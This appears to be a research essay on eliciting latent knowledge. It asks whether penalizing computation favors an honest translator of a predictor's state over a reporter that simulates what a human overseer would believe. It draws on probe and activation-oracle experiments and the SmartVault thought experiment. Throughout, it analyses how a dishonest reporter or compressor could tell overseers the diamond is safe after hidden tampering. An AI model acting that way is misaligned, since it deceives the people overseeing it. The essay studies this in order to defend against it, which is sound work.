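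A bigger predictor makes translation take more computation only if each of the overseer's concepts corresponds to more of the predictor's variables, as it would if the predictor went from modeling rigid bodies to modeling atoms. If the grid has a million times as many cells but gliders stay the same size, checking for a glider at a given place still means comparing a handful of cells. For questions like this, b is zero, and translation never comes to take more computation than simulating the overseer. If the grid and the objects all become ten times as wide and tall, each has 100 times as many cells. The computation needed for translation then grows in proportion to the predictor, so b is 1.

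## Whether translation gets more expensive as networks grow

The case against the speed penalty holds only if, at some size of predictor, translation begins to require more computation than simulation. In an online exchange about the 2021 report, Christiano said that a translator's computation may grow without limit as predictors grow, but that it isn't clear it could become arbitrarily large relative to the predictor's own. His example was a reporter with 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, which would grow without limit only because the predictor does.

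As the earlier illustration showed, the speed penalty still fails with a fixed ratio of that kind. For translation to take less computation than simulating the overseer at every predictor size, the ratio would have to shrink about as fast as the predictor grows.

### What the predictor counts as knowing

Christiano's hope for a limit rests on the informal criterion that a predictor knows a fact only if it uses the fact to lower its loss. He then sees some hope that

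translator's complexity ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor that uses the fact + a term that depends only on the overseer's model.

The reasoning is presumably that if the predictor uses a fact, some of its computation already responds to that fact, and a translator can reuse this computation. For example, if the predictor uses the diamond's position to forecast a reflection in a glass case, some part of it has to turn the position into pixels. But each pixel may depend on only a few points in space, with no step that gathers the points into a diamond, so the translator would have to do the gathering. The limit on the translator's computation would still hold, but it would be high because the part of the predictor that uses the position would include all of those points. A translator could therefore stay within the limit and still use more computation than a simulator.

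The exchange began with a post about how much work translation takes under three definitions of knowledge. The broadest definition includes anything that someone could infer from the predictor's state. If that state records how a row of dominoes stands, the reporter has to work out how they will fall, even if the predictor never did. This definition puts no limit on the reporter's work.

A narrower definition counts only what a program could report with reasonable effort. If you own a book that describes a fast way to sort lists, you know the method for practical purposes, because you can look it up. If your copy is encrypted, you don't. To make this precise, the post imagines a program that reads a full record of the predictor's run. It outputs whether it can determine the fact in this situation and, if so, what the fact is. (Without the option to decline, the program would have to be right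 in every situation, including those where the predictor has no idea.) The predictor knows the fact if some such program gives an answer and satisfies

K + log T < L,

where K is the program's length, T is its running time, and L is a threshold. If K is in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, then T must be less than 2^(L − K). With L = 60 and K = 20, for example, the program can take at most 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 × 10^12.

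This definition limits translation time, but only because anything that takes longer to translate doesn't count as knowledge. The limit also depends heavily on L, since raising L by one doubles the time allowed. According to the post, a predictor might know something in the ordinary sense without meeting the definition. For instance, a program that reports the fact correctly 95% of the time doesn't qualify, because the definition requires it to be right whenever it claims to have an answer.

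Even if a fast translator exists, training might not find it. The narrowest definition in the post is meant to address this by requiring the predictor to know what it knows. The post argues that to deceive you, a system has to know that a slightly different version of itself could tell you the truth. That might make the translation easier to find as well as to run, though the post doesn't formalize this.

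Christiano adds that arguments for the impossibility of translation very often rely on cases, such as the encrypted book, where it's unclear whether the predictor knows the answer at all. In other words, the harder it is to extract a fact from the predictor's state, the weaker the claim that the predictor was using it.

Another objection is that the physical world's finite complexity limits a translator's computation as well as its length. The computation needed to translate for a question about one room should therefore level off once the predictor models the most basic level of physics.

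The computation needed for translation could, however, stop growing only after it is far too large to be practical. The air in a room ten meters on each side contains about 2.5 × 10^28 molecules. If a translator had to visit each molecule once, it would use more than 10^16 times the 10^12 operations assumed earlier for simulating the overseer. The predictor's own compute budget probably sets a more useful limit. Training rewards detail only if it improves forecasts, and hardly any question about a diamond depends on individual air molecules.

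### Linear probes

If an experiment shows that a reader can recover the answer to a particular question from a network's state, translation for that question takes at most as much computation as the reader used. A reader's failure doesn't establish a minimum, because a better reader might succeed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* also distinguishes what a network's state contains from what a particular reader can put into words.

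The smallest readers are *linear probes*. At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + c.

A linear probe answers a yes-or-no question by computing a weighted sum of a layer's d activations, where a high score means yes. Once training has set the weights, each answer takes about 2d operations. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a probe needs about 8,200 operations. The model itself uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^10, which is about two million times as many.

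The computation needed to run a probe also grows slowly. Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, but its lists of activations are only twice as long. If larger networks keep roughly these proportions, a probe's computation grows as about the cube root of the network's size. At that rate, networks would not reach the crossover point for any question that a probe can answer.

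It is harder to establish whether probes can answer the questions that matter. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, when the prompt contains "Bob", the model labels a sum true only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 12 + 34 = 56 true and 12 + 34 = 46 false.

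Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set and tested them on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. On Alice's questions, the right answer matches what the model is about to say, so a probe can fit the labels by tracking either one. The two differ only on Bob's questions, much as the translator and the simulator differ only in scenes that fool the overseer.

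The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes given the correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. By this measure, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

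The share recovered rose with the base model's capability, which is the opposite of what you'd expect if larger models were harder to translate. But while probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false output. Recovery was also lower when Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, and lower again with more varied prompts.

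The best method also takes more computation than its formula includes. It reads the model's state once after adding "true" to the prompt and once after adding "false", so the model has to process two extra tokens. Processing them takes far more computation than the probe does, and the amount grows in proportion to the model's size. Simpler probes avoid this by reading the state at the end of the original prompt.

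Larger models have caused trouble for probes elsewhere. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested probes for deception on models of four sizes.

 

In this 2026 paper, probe robustness rose from 0.652 at 1 billion parameters to 0.759 at 4 billion, then fell to 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion. Probes trained on text in more varied styles did equally well at 4 and 27 billion parameters, so the larger model needed better training data but no more computation per answer. It's less clear what the probes detected, because they reacted to prompts that told the model to deceive whether or not its output was deceptive.

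### Readers that answer in sentences

A probe answers one fixed question, whereas a reporter should answer any question the overseer can ask. Researchers have started training language models to do this. In one method, LatentQA, a model learns from examples that pair another model's activations with a question and its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews LatentQA and lists generalization beyond the training examples as one of the method's open problems.

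Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on about a million varied examples. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model it reads (the subject) with a small set of added weights, so its computation per token is about the same as the subject's and grows in proportion to it. The oracle receives activations in place of some of the words in its prompt, followed by an ordinary question. An oracle for an 8-billion-parameter subject that processes 60 tokens in total, including activations, question and answer, uses about 10^12 operations, over a hundred million times as many as a probe.

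That growth comes from starting with a copy of the subject, so it doesn't show that translation needs a reader that large. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts a much narrower channel between subject and reader. An encoder compares each token's activations with 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the 16 strongest. A decoder, again an adapted copy of the subject, has to answer the question from those concepts alone.

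| Part of a reader for an 8-billion-parameter subject | Operations per token | Share of the subject's own work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 8 × 10^3 | 0.00005% |
| Encoder with 32,768 concepts | 2.7 × 10^8 | 1.7% |
| Adapted copy of the subject | 1.6 × 10^10 | 100% |

With enough training, the decoder matched a LatentQA reader that saw all of the activations. The questions were about what the subject assumed about its user, such as the user's age or gender. For questions like these, the encoder seems to extract enough information with under 2% of the subject's compute, and the decoder uses the rest of the compute to process the question and write an answer. On some more complex tasks, the narrow channel reduced accuracy.

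Oracles are still far from reliable. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that give hints about a secret word but never output it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, the models had learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle was given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It gave the right fact about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so the oracles missed most of the facts those models could produce when asked.

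No reader recovered most of these facts, so there is no known upper limit on the computation needed to translate them. The failures may have more to do with training than with computation. Karvonen and colleagues found that training on more data and more varied tasks usually improved accuracy, and this doesn't change the computation needed for each answer.

Translation could also take more computation if the reader needs more of the network's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tested whether oracles could explain why a model backtracks in its reasoning, and accuracy rose steeply with the number of token positions they could read. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle, built from a 27-billion-parameter model, that receives activations from every layer of the subject model. If a fact is spread over more positions and layers in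 larger models, translation will take more computation even if reading each position still takes little.

### Small readers and large subjects

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on scale. It uses a trained adapter to convert the activations of one model, the subject, into inputs that another model, the reader, can use. Researchers can therefore vary the size of either model while keeping the other fixed.

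| Reader's parameters | Subject | Loss (lower is better) | Similarity to correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | Gemma, 4 billion | 1.679 | 0.354 |
| 4 billion | Llama, 8 billion | 1.639 | 0.369 |
| 4 billion | Gemma, 12 billion | 1.659 | 0.355 |
| 4 billion | Yi, 34 billion | 1.584 | 0.377 |
| 0.6 billion | Llama, 8 billion | 1.917 | 0.323 |
| 8 billion | Llama, 8 billion | 1.563 | 0.368 |
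| 14 billion | Llama, 8 billion | 1.505 | 0.388 |

The 4-billion-parameter reader did best on the largest subject, which had more than eight times as many parameters as the reader. These results give no evidence that a larger subject needs a larger reader. For a given subject, making the reader 23 times larger, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, raised the similarity score only from 0.323 to 0.388, and some of that improvement may come from better language skills.

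These results are only weak evidence about the premise, though. The readers answered questions about things like a person's profession or the gist of the text, in passages of at most 64 tokens. Such questions don't get harder as the subject grows. Christiano and colleagues worry about facts that only a large predictor can work out, using concepts the overseer lacks. The subjects also came from different model families, and even the best scores leave plenty of room for improvement.

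A model's similarity to the model it explains may matter more than its size. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each description by how well it predicted when the feature would be active, with 100 as a perfect score. On full activations, a type of input not included in training, the 8B model scored 49.7 when explaining itself, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6. The 70B model's score rose to 33.8 when they first trained the layer that converts the 8B model's activations into the 70B model's format.

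So a reader with nearly nine times the computation did worse, and aligning the two formats better closed much of the gap. This is consistent with translation taking little computation when the reader already shares the subject's concepts. It is less reassuring about an overseer, whose concepts may have little in common with the predictor's.

### Whether readers track truth or belief

A correct answer puts a limit on translation cost only if the reader got it from the subject's state. The reader might instead have recovered the text the subject was reading and answered from that. Or, as *Current activation oracles are hard to use* points out, it might have reasoned to the answer from its own knowledge, without using the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracle's own knowledge dominated its answers on topics censored in Chinese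 models.

The same paper tested models that changed an answer to please the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell these justifications from honest reasoning. This is a bad sign for elicitation, because a reporter is most useful when innocent-looking output was produced for a bad reason.

Another kind of reader, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into an English description and then tries to rebuild the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the part that writes the description as a complete copy of the subject. Some evidence suggests that the descriptions contain more than the text the subject read. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged hidden attributes, such as an essay writer's native language,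 more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the essays, for almost every wording of the question.

But a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without accurately explaining what the activation represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes still classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. There is also slight evidence that translation gets harder with scale. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on, and the quality of the rebuilt activations dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

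None of these experiments separates truth from human belief in the way the SmartVault requires. That would require questions where people are wrong, the predictor is right, and the experimenters have some other way to know the answer. Bob's questions come close, but his errors come from simple rules that the experimenters chose and the model learned in fine-tuning, not from a careful overseer's reasoning about misleading evidence.

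A linear probe does too little computation to simulate an overseer, so it can report an overseer's belief only if the network already represents that belief. Language models may well represent such beliefs, since they learn to predict what people write. A probe for human belief would then take exactly as much computation as a probe for truth, and a speed penalty wouldn't favor either one. Using a larger reader, such as a full language model, creates a different problem, because it has enough computation to work out what a person would think by itself.

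Language models are also favorable test cases because they learn mostly from human text, which encourages representations based on human concepts. Training a predictor on camera footage and actions encourages this less. The evidence makes it likely that many facts can be read from today's language models with little computation, and that this will remain true for a while as those models grow. It doesn't rule out the predictor in ARC's counterexample, whose concepts move further from the overseer's as it gets larger.

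### Making the predictor think through an imitated human

Developers might try to prevent that drift during training. Alex Turner's *ELK Proposal* would make the predictor do part of its computation in an imitation of the human overseer's net. This is meant to make translation useful for prediction, so that the predictor has to find a good mapping into human concepts to lower its loss.

Suppose the predictor has 100 steps to make a forecast. After 40 steps, an encoder writes the predictor's state into the imitated net, which runs for 20 steps. A decoder then passes the results back, and the predictor runs the last 40. To answer a question, the encoder writes the final state into the imitated net, and a reporter reads the answer from there. Training never changes the imitated net, but varies when the handoff happens and what share of the steps the imitated net runs. This should make it hard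 for the encoder to translate honestly when the predictor needs help and dishonestly when someone asks a question.

If the encoder is faithful, the reporter only has to learn how a person looks up an answer in their own model of the world, which is equally hard however large the predictor gets. The predictor may also come to reason in ways that are easier to translate, since it has to pass its work through human concepts. Turner notes that this could make its forecasts somewhat worse. At run time, developers could set the human's share to zero and use the encoder only for questions.

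The growing cost remains, however, because the encoder now has to do the translation. Turner credits Leo Gao with the objection that the comparison between the growing cost of translation and the fixed cost of simulating the human then applies to the encoder. The encoder might do better to simulate the human, write the expected answer into the imitated net, and store its own calculations in the rest of that net.

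Evan Hubinger gave a counterexample that doesn't depend on cost. The encoder could show the imitated human what extra, imaginary cameras would record. In the training scenes, this footage would be accurate and help with the forecast. In other scenes, something could fool the imaginary cameras too, and the imitated human would believe that the diamond was safe even though the predictor's internal state indicated that it was gone. Turner accepts this as a definite counterexample and is 90% confident that no simple design of this kind avoids all counterexamples.

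## Hard inference and the work the predictor has already done

The case against the speed penalty rests on the assumption that simulating the overseer takes H operations, however large the predictor gets. That is right only if a fixed amount of inference is enough to match the overseer's answers. Some questions need far more inference than others, and developers choose the training questions. If they could find questions that take a lot of computation to answer from the footage but little to answer from the predictor's state, the translator might need less computation than the simulation at any predictor size.

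### An operator who knows the plan

Such questions are hard to label, because an overseer who relies on the footage would have to do the same computationally demanding inference. To avoid this, Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the SmartVault by hand, try to fool other people who see only the footage and the actions, and then write the labels. The operator, who is now the overseer, can correctly label scenes that would mislead an equally intelligent observer, because the operator knows what the actions were for.

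Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that the camera is working, but the operator has labeled it as not working. An observer who checks three vulnerabilities at random has only a 3% chance of including number 9, so a reporter that copies the observer's reasoning will get most scenes like this wrong.

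The operator starts with an idea and works out its effects. This is easier than the observer's job of inferring the idea from its effects, for the same reason that a Bayes net is easier to run forwards than backwards.

But a human simulator can do best-effort inference, which here means checking all 100 vulnerabilities instead of three. If one check takes 10^10 operations, checking all of them takes 10^12, compared with 3 × 10^10 for the observer's three. Christiano and colleagues assume that everyone shares the same net, so the observer could follow the operator's whole plan if someone explained it. A thorough enough search of that net will therefore find the plan, and the simulator will match every label.

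Perfect inference in the human net isn't feasible in general, but the simulator only has to do as well as the translator, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it will. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal, it must have identified the vulnerability that the operator used, and a reporter doing its best in the human net should identify it too. If the operator's trick fooled the predictor, the translator would also give the wrong answer. The new labels don't favor the translator in either case.

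Outside training, this simulator still fails to report the attack that relies on unfamiliar transistor physics. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained on operators' labels would more likely infer that the operator hit on the actions by chance and was as surprised as anyone else than work out what the operator of that attack must have known.

The argument that the simulator will keep up has a gap. The predictor may have needed an enormous amount of computation to identify the vulnerability, and the simulator has to find it again from the footage. The simulator can check a list of 100 vulnerabilities in full, but if the operator's plan uses five different ones in a particular order, there are about 9 billion possible plans. If each step leaves its own trace, the simulator can check the steps separately, which takes at most 500 checks. The search takes a lot of computation only if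 a partly correct guess looks no better than a completely wrong one.

### What the translator can reuse

The translator can use the inference that the predictor has already done for its forecast, while the simulator has to redo it from the footage and the actions. Christiano and colleagues think this advantage may grow with the size of the predictor, because a larger predictor does more inference that a translator can reuse.

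How much the advantage matters depends on the question. Some questions are *easy*, meaning anyone can answer them from the footage with little inference, such as whether the operator taped a photograph over the lens. Others are *presolved*, meaning the predictor has already worked out the answer, but working it out again from the footage would take a lot of computation. The rest are *unsolved*, meaning even the predictor hasn't worked out the answer.

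Once the predictor is past the crossover point, only presolved questions can make the speed penalty favor the translator. On these questions, the simulator has to either do the inference or risk a wrong answer, while the translator does neither. Easy questions don't help the translator, since the simulator answers them correctly in H operations or fewer. Unsolved questions don't help it either, since both reporters have to guess.

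The earlier model of the two costs can include this. Let q be the share of training questions that are presolved, and let s be the share of the predictor's n operations that went into solving each one. Suppose that the simulator needs the same number of operations to solve it again, and that translation takes a fixed fraction a of the predictor's computation. Then, averaged over the training questions,

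translation cost = a × n,

simulation cost = H + q × s × n.

Both costs now grow with the predictor. If q × s is at least as large as a, the translator is cheaper at every size and there is no crossover. Otherwise the crossover is at

n = H/(a − q × s).

With a = 0.001 and H = 10^12, as before, suppose each presolved question took a tenth of the predictor's computation. If 2% of the training questions are presolved, q × s is 0.002 and the crossover disappears. If only 0.5% are presolved, q × s is 0.0005 and the crossover moves from 10^15 to 2 × 10^15 operations.

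The assumption that the simulator needs as many operations as the predictor could be wrong in either direction. The simulator might need more, because it has to work with the overseer's concepts, which may be worse suited to the problem than the predictor's. It might need fewer, because it has the forecast footage, which may contain clues the predictor lacked during its inference.

The effect of a speed penalty also depends on what developers penalize, such as running time or the depth of a circuit (the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another). *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* raises this objection to the claim that a speed penalty should always favor reusing the predictor's net over mapping it to the human net, which takes explicit computation.

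A penalty on depth alone would remove much of the translator's advantage, because the simulator could check all the vulnerabilities in parallel, just as a translator could check the predictor's nodes. A penalty on total operations would count every check, including those run in parallel.

### An encrypted message

Encryption makes it easy to create a hard inference problem. An operator can write and encrypt a message in moments, but an observer without the key might need exponential time to recover it. Christiano and colleagues use this to show that exact inference in the human net can't always be feasible. They also point out that such problems may not help in training, because neither reporter may be able to recover the message.

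The label can help only if the predictor's state represents the original text, or *plaintext*, and we have little reason to expect this when the encryption is good. The encrypted text looks like random letters to anyone who can't break the code, so a predictor that forecasts random letters does about as well as it can. Information about the plaintext would lower the predictor's loss only if the plaintext affected something else in the footage, and even then the predictor would have to be able to recover the plaintext.

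Suppose the vault's software decrypts the message and turns on a lamp whose color depends on every word. A predictor that recovers the plaintext can forecast the color. The operator then asks whether the message tells a courier to use the north door, and labels the answer from memory. The simulator can see the encrypted text and the lamp, but the color provides almost no information about the door.

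The length of the key determines whether this question is easy, presolved or unsolved. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values. Suppose testing one value takes 1,000 operations, there is no faster way to break the code than trying every value, and the predictor uses 10^16 operations for a forecast.

| Key | Operations to test every value | Predictor | Translator | Simulator | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
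| 20 bits | 10^9 | Recovers the text | Reads it | Recovers it for less than H | Easy |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^15 | Recovers the text | Reads it | Spends up to 1.1 × 10^15, or guesses | Presolved |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^41 | Can't recover the text | Guesses | Guesses | Unsolved |

The 40-bit key is the only one of the three that separates the reporters. (The example is artificial. It has the predictor spend about a tenth of its computation on the color of one lamp, which training would encourage only if the lamp mattered a great deal to the forecast.)

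Keys are useful only if they are between about 30 and 43 bits long. The simulator can test every value of a shorter key within the 10^12 operations it already uses, and the predictor can't test every value of a longer one. Making the predictor a thousand times larger raises the upper limit by only ten bits. Developers could use keys of many lengths so that some fall within the range, but they would have to know roughly how much inference the predictor does, and they would use many of their labels on questions that don't help.

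### What the training questions have to do

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample to the speed penalty is that the inference problems in training may not be hard enough. If the simulator could answer every training question with exact inference in the human net, its cost would be constant again, and the crossover would return. The world does contain problems that defeat exact inference, but they matter only if they affect the answers in training. To rule out the counterexample, developers would need to meet three requirements:

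1. The training questions include sufficiently hard inference problems.
2. The translator answers those questions correctly.
3. No other change to the simulator saves more time than translation does.

Even so, Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones. They can't rule out that a clever dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage, and they leave the search for one to further research. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a post that credits discussions with Christiano and Xu, quotes this passage as an example of optimism about penalizing computation. I would call it an open possibility, since nobody has described a dataset that meets all three requirements.

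How hard the problems must be depends on the size of the predictor. Suppose that 2% of the training questions use 40-bit keys, whatever the predictor's size. The simulator's average computation rises from 10^12 to about 2.3 × 10^13 operations, which moves the crossover from 10^15 to 2.3 × 10^16. Both figures then stay fixed. For the translator to keep using less computation than the simulator, developers would have to make the problems harder as the predictor grows.

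In a practical attempt, Christiano and colleagues would look for scenes that are as computationally demanding as possible for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They have no good recipe for creating such scenes and would rely on highly skilled people to invent them. Comparing a reporter's answers across many scenes might be another source of hard problems.

Some entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest tried to make the simulator's work harder by randomly hiding parts of the input. If the footage might contain a clue to what really happened, the simulator would have to work out whether the overseer had seen it. But a modified simulator could give the best answer possible under this uncertainty, and it might still be much simpler and faster than a translator. The Alignment Research Center accepts that inference from incomplete observations can be harder,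 but points out that this affects any predictor working from them.

The second requirement also has this problem, because whatever makes a question harder for the simulator may also stop the predictor from solving it. The operator's advantage comes from private knowledge of the plan, which the predictor doesn't have either. The predictor has to infer the answer from evidence the simulator also has, by doing inference that the simulator doesn't have the compute to do. So developers need questions where the inference is very useful for prediction, which usually means that the answer changes what the cameras will show.

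The third requirement seems the hardest to meet, because the developers have to rule out shortcuts that they may not have thought of. With a very strong speed penalty, the fastest reporter is a lookup table that stores the answer to every training question. Developers can prevent this by also penalizing description length, but that penalty applies to the translator as well. If λ is the weight on time and μ the weight on length, then adding a translation procedure to a reporter lowers the total only when

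λ × time saved > μ × length added.

A translator can get longer as the predictor grows, so the time it saves has to grow too. It must also save more time per unit of length than any other addition would.

One rival is a simulator that reuses some of the predictor's work. In the vulnerability example, it could read 100 yes-or-no answers from the predictor's state, one for each vulnerability, and then run the overseer's inference without repeating the search. It would match the operator's labels without working out how the predictor represents the diamond's location. In the attack that uses transistor physics, all 100 answers would be no, and the reporter would report that the diamond is safe.

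A similar problem came up in contest entries that, like Turner's proposal, have the predictor hand part of its work to a model of the human net. Simulating the overseer would save the predictor no computation, because it would have to do that model's work first. But the Alignment Research Center found that the predictor could save even more computation than it would through honest translation by describing an imaginary room to the model. The room would contain a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and the computer's output would be crucial to what happens next, so the model would have to do that calculation. The description would be very useful to the predictor but have almost nothing to do with the real scene.

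### Translation as one part of the reporter

Christiano and colleagues don't expect the reporter with the lowest total loss to be completely honest. They would be satisfied if it contained a direct translator, even if it also used other tricks. They think the hardest part is finding any training question for which translation is the best method.

The encrypted messages show why a reporter might combine methods. Take the predictor with 10^16 operations and a training set where 2% of the questions involve a 40-bit key and the rest are easy. A mixed reporter could simulate the overseer on the easy questions and translate the predictor's internal state only for encrypted messages.

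| Reporter | Easy question | 40-bit question | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human simulator | 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^13 |
| Direct translator | 10^13 | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Mixed reporter | 10^12 | 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^12 |

(The simulator's operation count for a 40-bit question excludes the 10^12 operations of ordinary inference, which the average includes.) Because of the hard questions, translation takes less computation on average than simulation, but the mixed reporter needs only about an eighth of the translator's computation. It gives the same answers in training, but in a tampered scene with no encrypted message, it would simulate the overseer and report that the diamond is safe.

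Hidden tampering makes better training material than encryption because it is harder to spot. An encrypted message is easy to detect, so the reporter can use it as a cue to translate. An operator's tampering is supposed to look like an ordinary scene. If training includes enough such scenes, the reporter can't determine from the footage when simulation is safe, and it has to consult the predictor's state whenever someone asks about the diamond. It might still read only the 100 facts about known vulnerabilities, though, so consulting the state more often doesn't guarantee a full translation.

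In one case from the contest, the Alignment Research Center also expected a mixture. Some entries trained another model to compress the predictor's state, so that the compressed state could still be used to answer many questions but no longer revealed what the overseer would see. A dishonest compressor could work out how likely the overseer would consider each possible world, pick a world from that distribution, and encode it as briefly as possible. The result would be shorter than any code that allows honest translation, because it leaves out everything that means nothing to the overseer.

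The most straightforward way to do inference is to go through every possible world, which would take far too much computation. The Alignment Research Center said that this does make a bad reporter's job harder, and that its counterexample needs the further pessimistic assumption that an approximation requiring little computation exists. In practice, it expected the best compressor to use something like translation in some places and something more like imitation in others.

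A mixed reporter is useful only if developers can extract the translator from it. If they knew all the other tricks in advance, they could search for a translator that gives good answers and incurs a low speed penalty when combined with those tricks. By assumption, the best combination includes translation, so the search wouldn't select a simulator. The developers could then discard the tricks and keep the translator.

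In general, the developers won't know the tricks, which depend on the predictor, the overseer's model and the training data. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest *imitative generalization*, a method that searches for information a person can use to do a task well, instead of training a network to do the whole task. Here, the search would look for information that helps a person with AI assistants get the lowest total loss on the training questions, including the speed penalty. Such information might be a way to translate the predictor's variables or a shortcut for guessing labels. Afterwards, the developers would ask the same person to use that information to answer truthfully.

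The method depends on the person being able to tell which pieces of information describe the world and which only help to predict labels. The reporter might also contain only clues for working out the translation, rather than a finished translator. Christiano and colleagues think human judgment could make the search better than ordinary gradient descent at finding useful information. But the information has to be in a form a person can use, which may take more computation than building the same tricks directly into a network. If it takes much more, the method fails the competitiveness requirement even when it finds the translator.

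## Giving the overseer more computation than the predictor

Developers can also try to make simulation take more computation by having the overseer do more work before writing each label, since a human simulator has to match those labels. If the overseer used thousands of times as much computation on a label as the predictor uses on a forecast, simulation might take more computation than translation, even for a very large predictor.

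The idea came up when a reader of the 2021 report questioned whether simulating the overseer takes a fixed amount of work. The overseer is supposed to learn as much from AI helpers as the budget allows. Developers who can afford a bigger predictor can also afford more help, so the overseer should become harder to simulate. Christiano agreed that this applies to both description length and computation time, but he had two reasons for relying more on time.

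Christiano thinks there may be a limit to how complicated a model of the world people can arrive at by doing science, whereas developers might always be able to find harder computational problems. Training helpers with many parameters of their own would also take a lot of extra computation, so he imagines that they share parameters with the predictor, in which case they may not contain much complexity that the predictor lacks. Computation doesn't have this problem, because he expects that a fairly small number of high-quality labels can rule out the bad reporters, which lets developers use an enormous amount of computation on each label. He said he didn't hold these views very strongly.

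### The budget for one label

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate how much the overseer could spend. A network with N parameters uses about 2N operations to process one token. Training on that token takes about 6N, because the training procedure also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Suppose developers spend an extra share s of this amount on L labels. Then

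operations per label = 6ND × s/L.

A forward pass, which is one run of the network on one token, takes 2N operations. Dividing by this gives

forward passes per label = 3sD/L.

The number of forward passes available per label doesn't depend on the size of the network. For example, with 10^13 training tokens and 1% of the training compute divided among 100,000 labels, each label gets 3 million forward passes.

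A forecast will usually take more than one forward pass. If it takes 1,000, the overseer can spend as much on one label as the predictor spends on 3,000 forecasts. The number of labels makes a big difference:

| Labels | Forward passes per label | Equivalent number of forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 300 million | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 million | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 30,000 | 30 |
| 1 billion | 300 | 0.3 |

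The overseer's extra computation meets the competitiveness requirement. It adds 1% to the computation for training and nothing at run time, because the overseer writes labels only during training. But the 1% covers only running the helpers, not training them. Training a separate helper as big as the predictor on the same amount of data would double the computation for training, so it matters that the helpers share the predictor's parameters.

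Each label's budget is only s/L of the training computation, or one ten-millionth in the illustration. That is too little for an overseer to rediscover something that took the predictor a large part of its training to learn. Developers could use some of the 1% for work that helps with every label, such as having the helpers teach the overseer some physics, but a simulator would have to learn the same physics only once. To raise the simulation cost on every question, the overseer has to do computation specific to each scene, whose result a simulator can't reuse.

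### How few labels might be enough

Christiano didn't give evidence that a small number of labels would be enough, but Mallen and Belrose (2024) provide some in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They measured how many correct labels it takes to get a language model to use what it already knows. In one experiment, they fine-tuned three models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. With 256 or 1,024 labels, Llama-3-70B gave answers that reflected most of its knowledge, but the 8B model didn't do so reliably. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten labels, although its earlier training may have made these questions unusually easy for it.

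If larger models need fewer labels, the computation available for each label could be even greater than in the illustration. But the experiment tested only whether the models gave correct answers. People know the answers to exam questions, so a model that reports the truth gets the same score as one that reports what an expert would say. Ruling out a simulator might take many more labels than getting correct answers does.

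Very small training sets also make it easier for a reporter to memorize the labels. The answers to 100,000 yes-or-no questions fit in 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, plus whatever the reporter needs to recognize each question. A length penalty, the remedy for lookup tables, works only if the translator is shorter than this table. Cutting the number of labels to 1,000 would give the overseer a hundred times as much computation for each, but it would also make the table about a hundred times shorter. (Gradient descent doesn't search for the shortest reporter, so this is only a rough guide to what training would find.)

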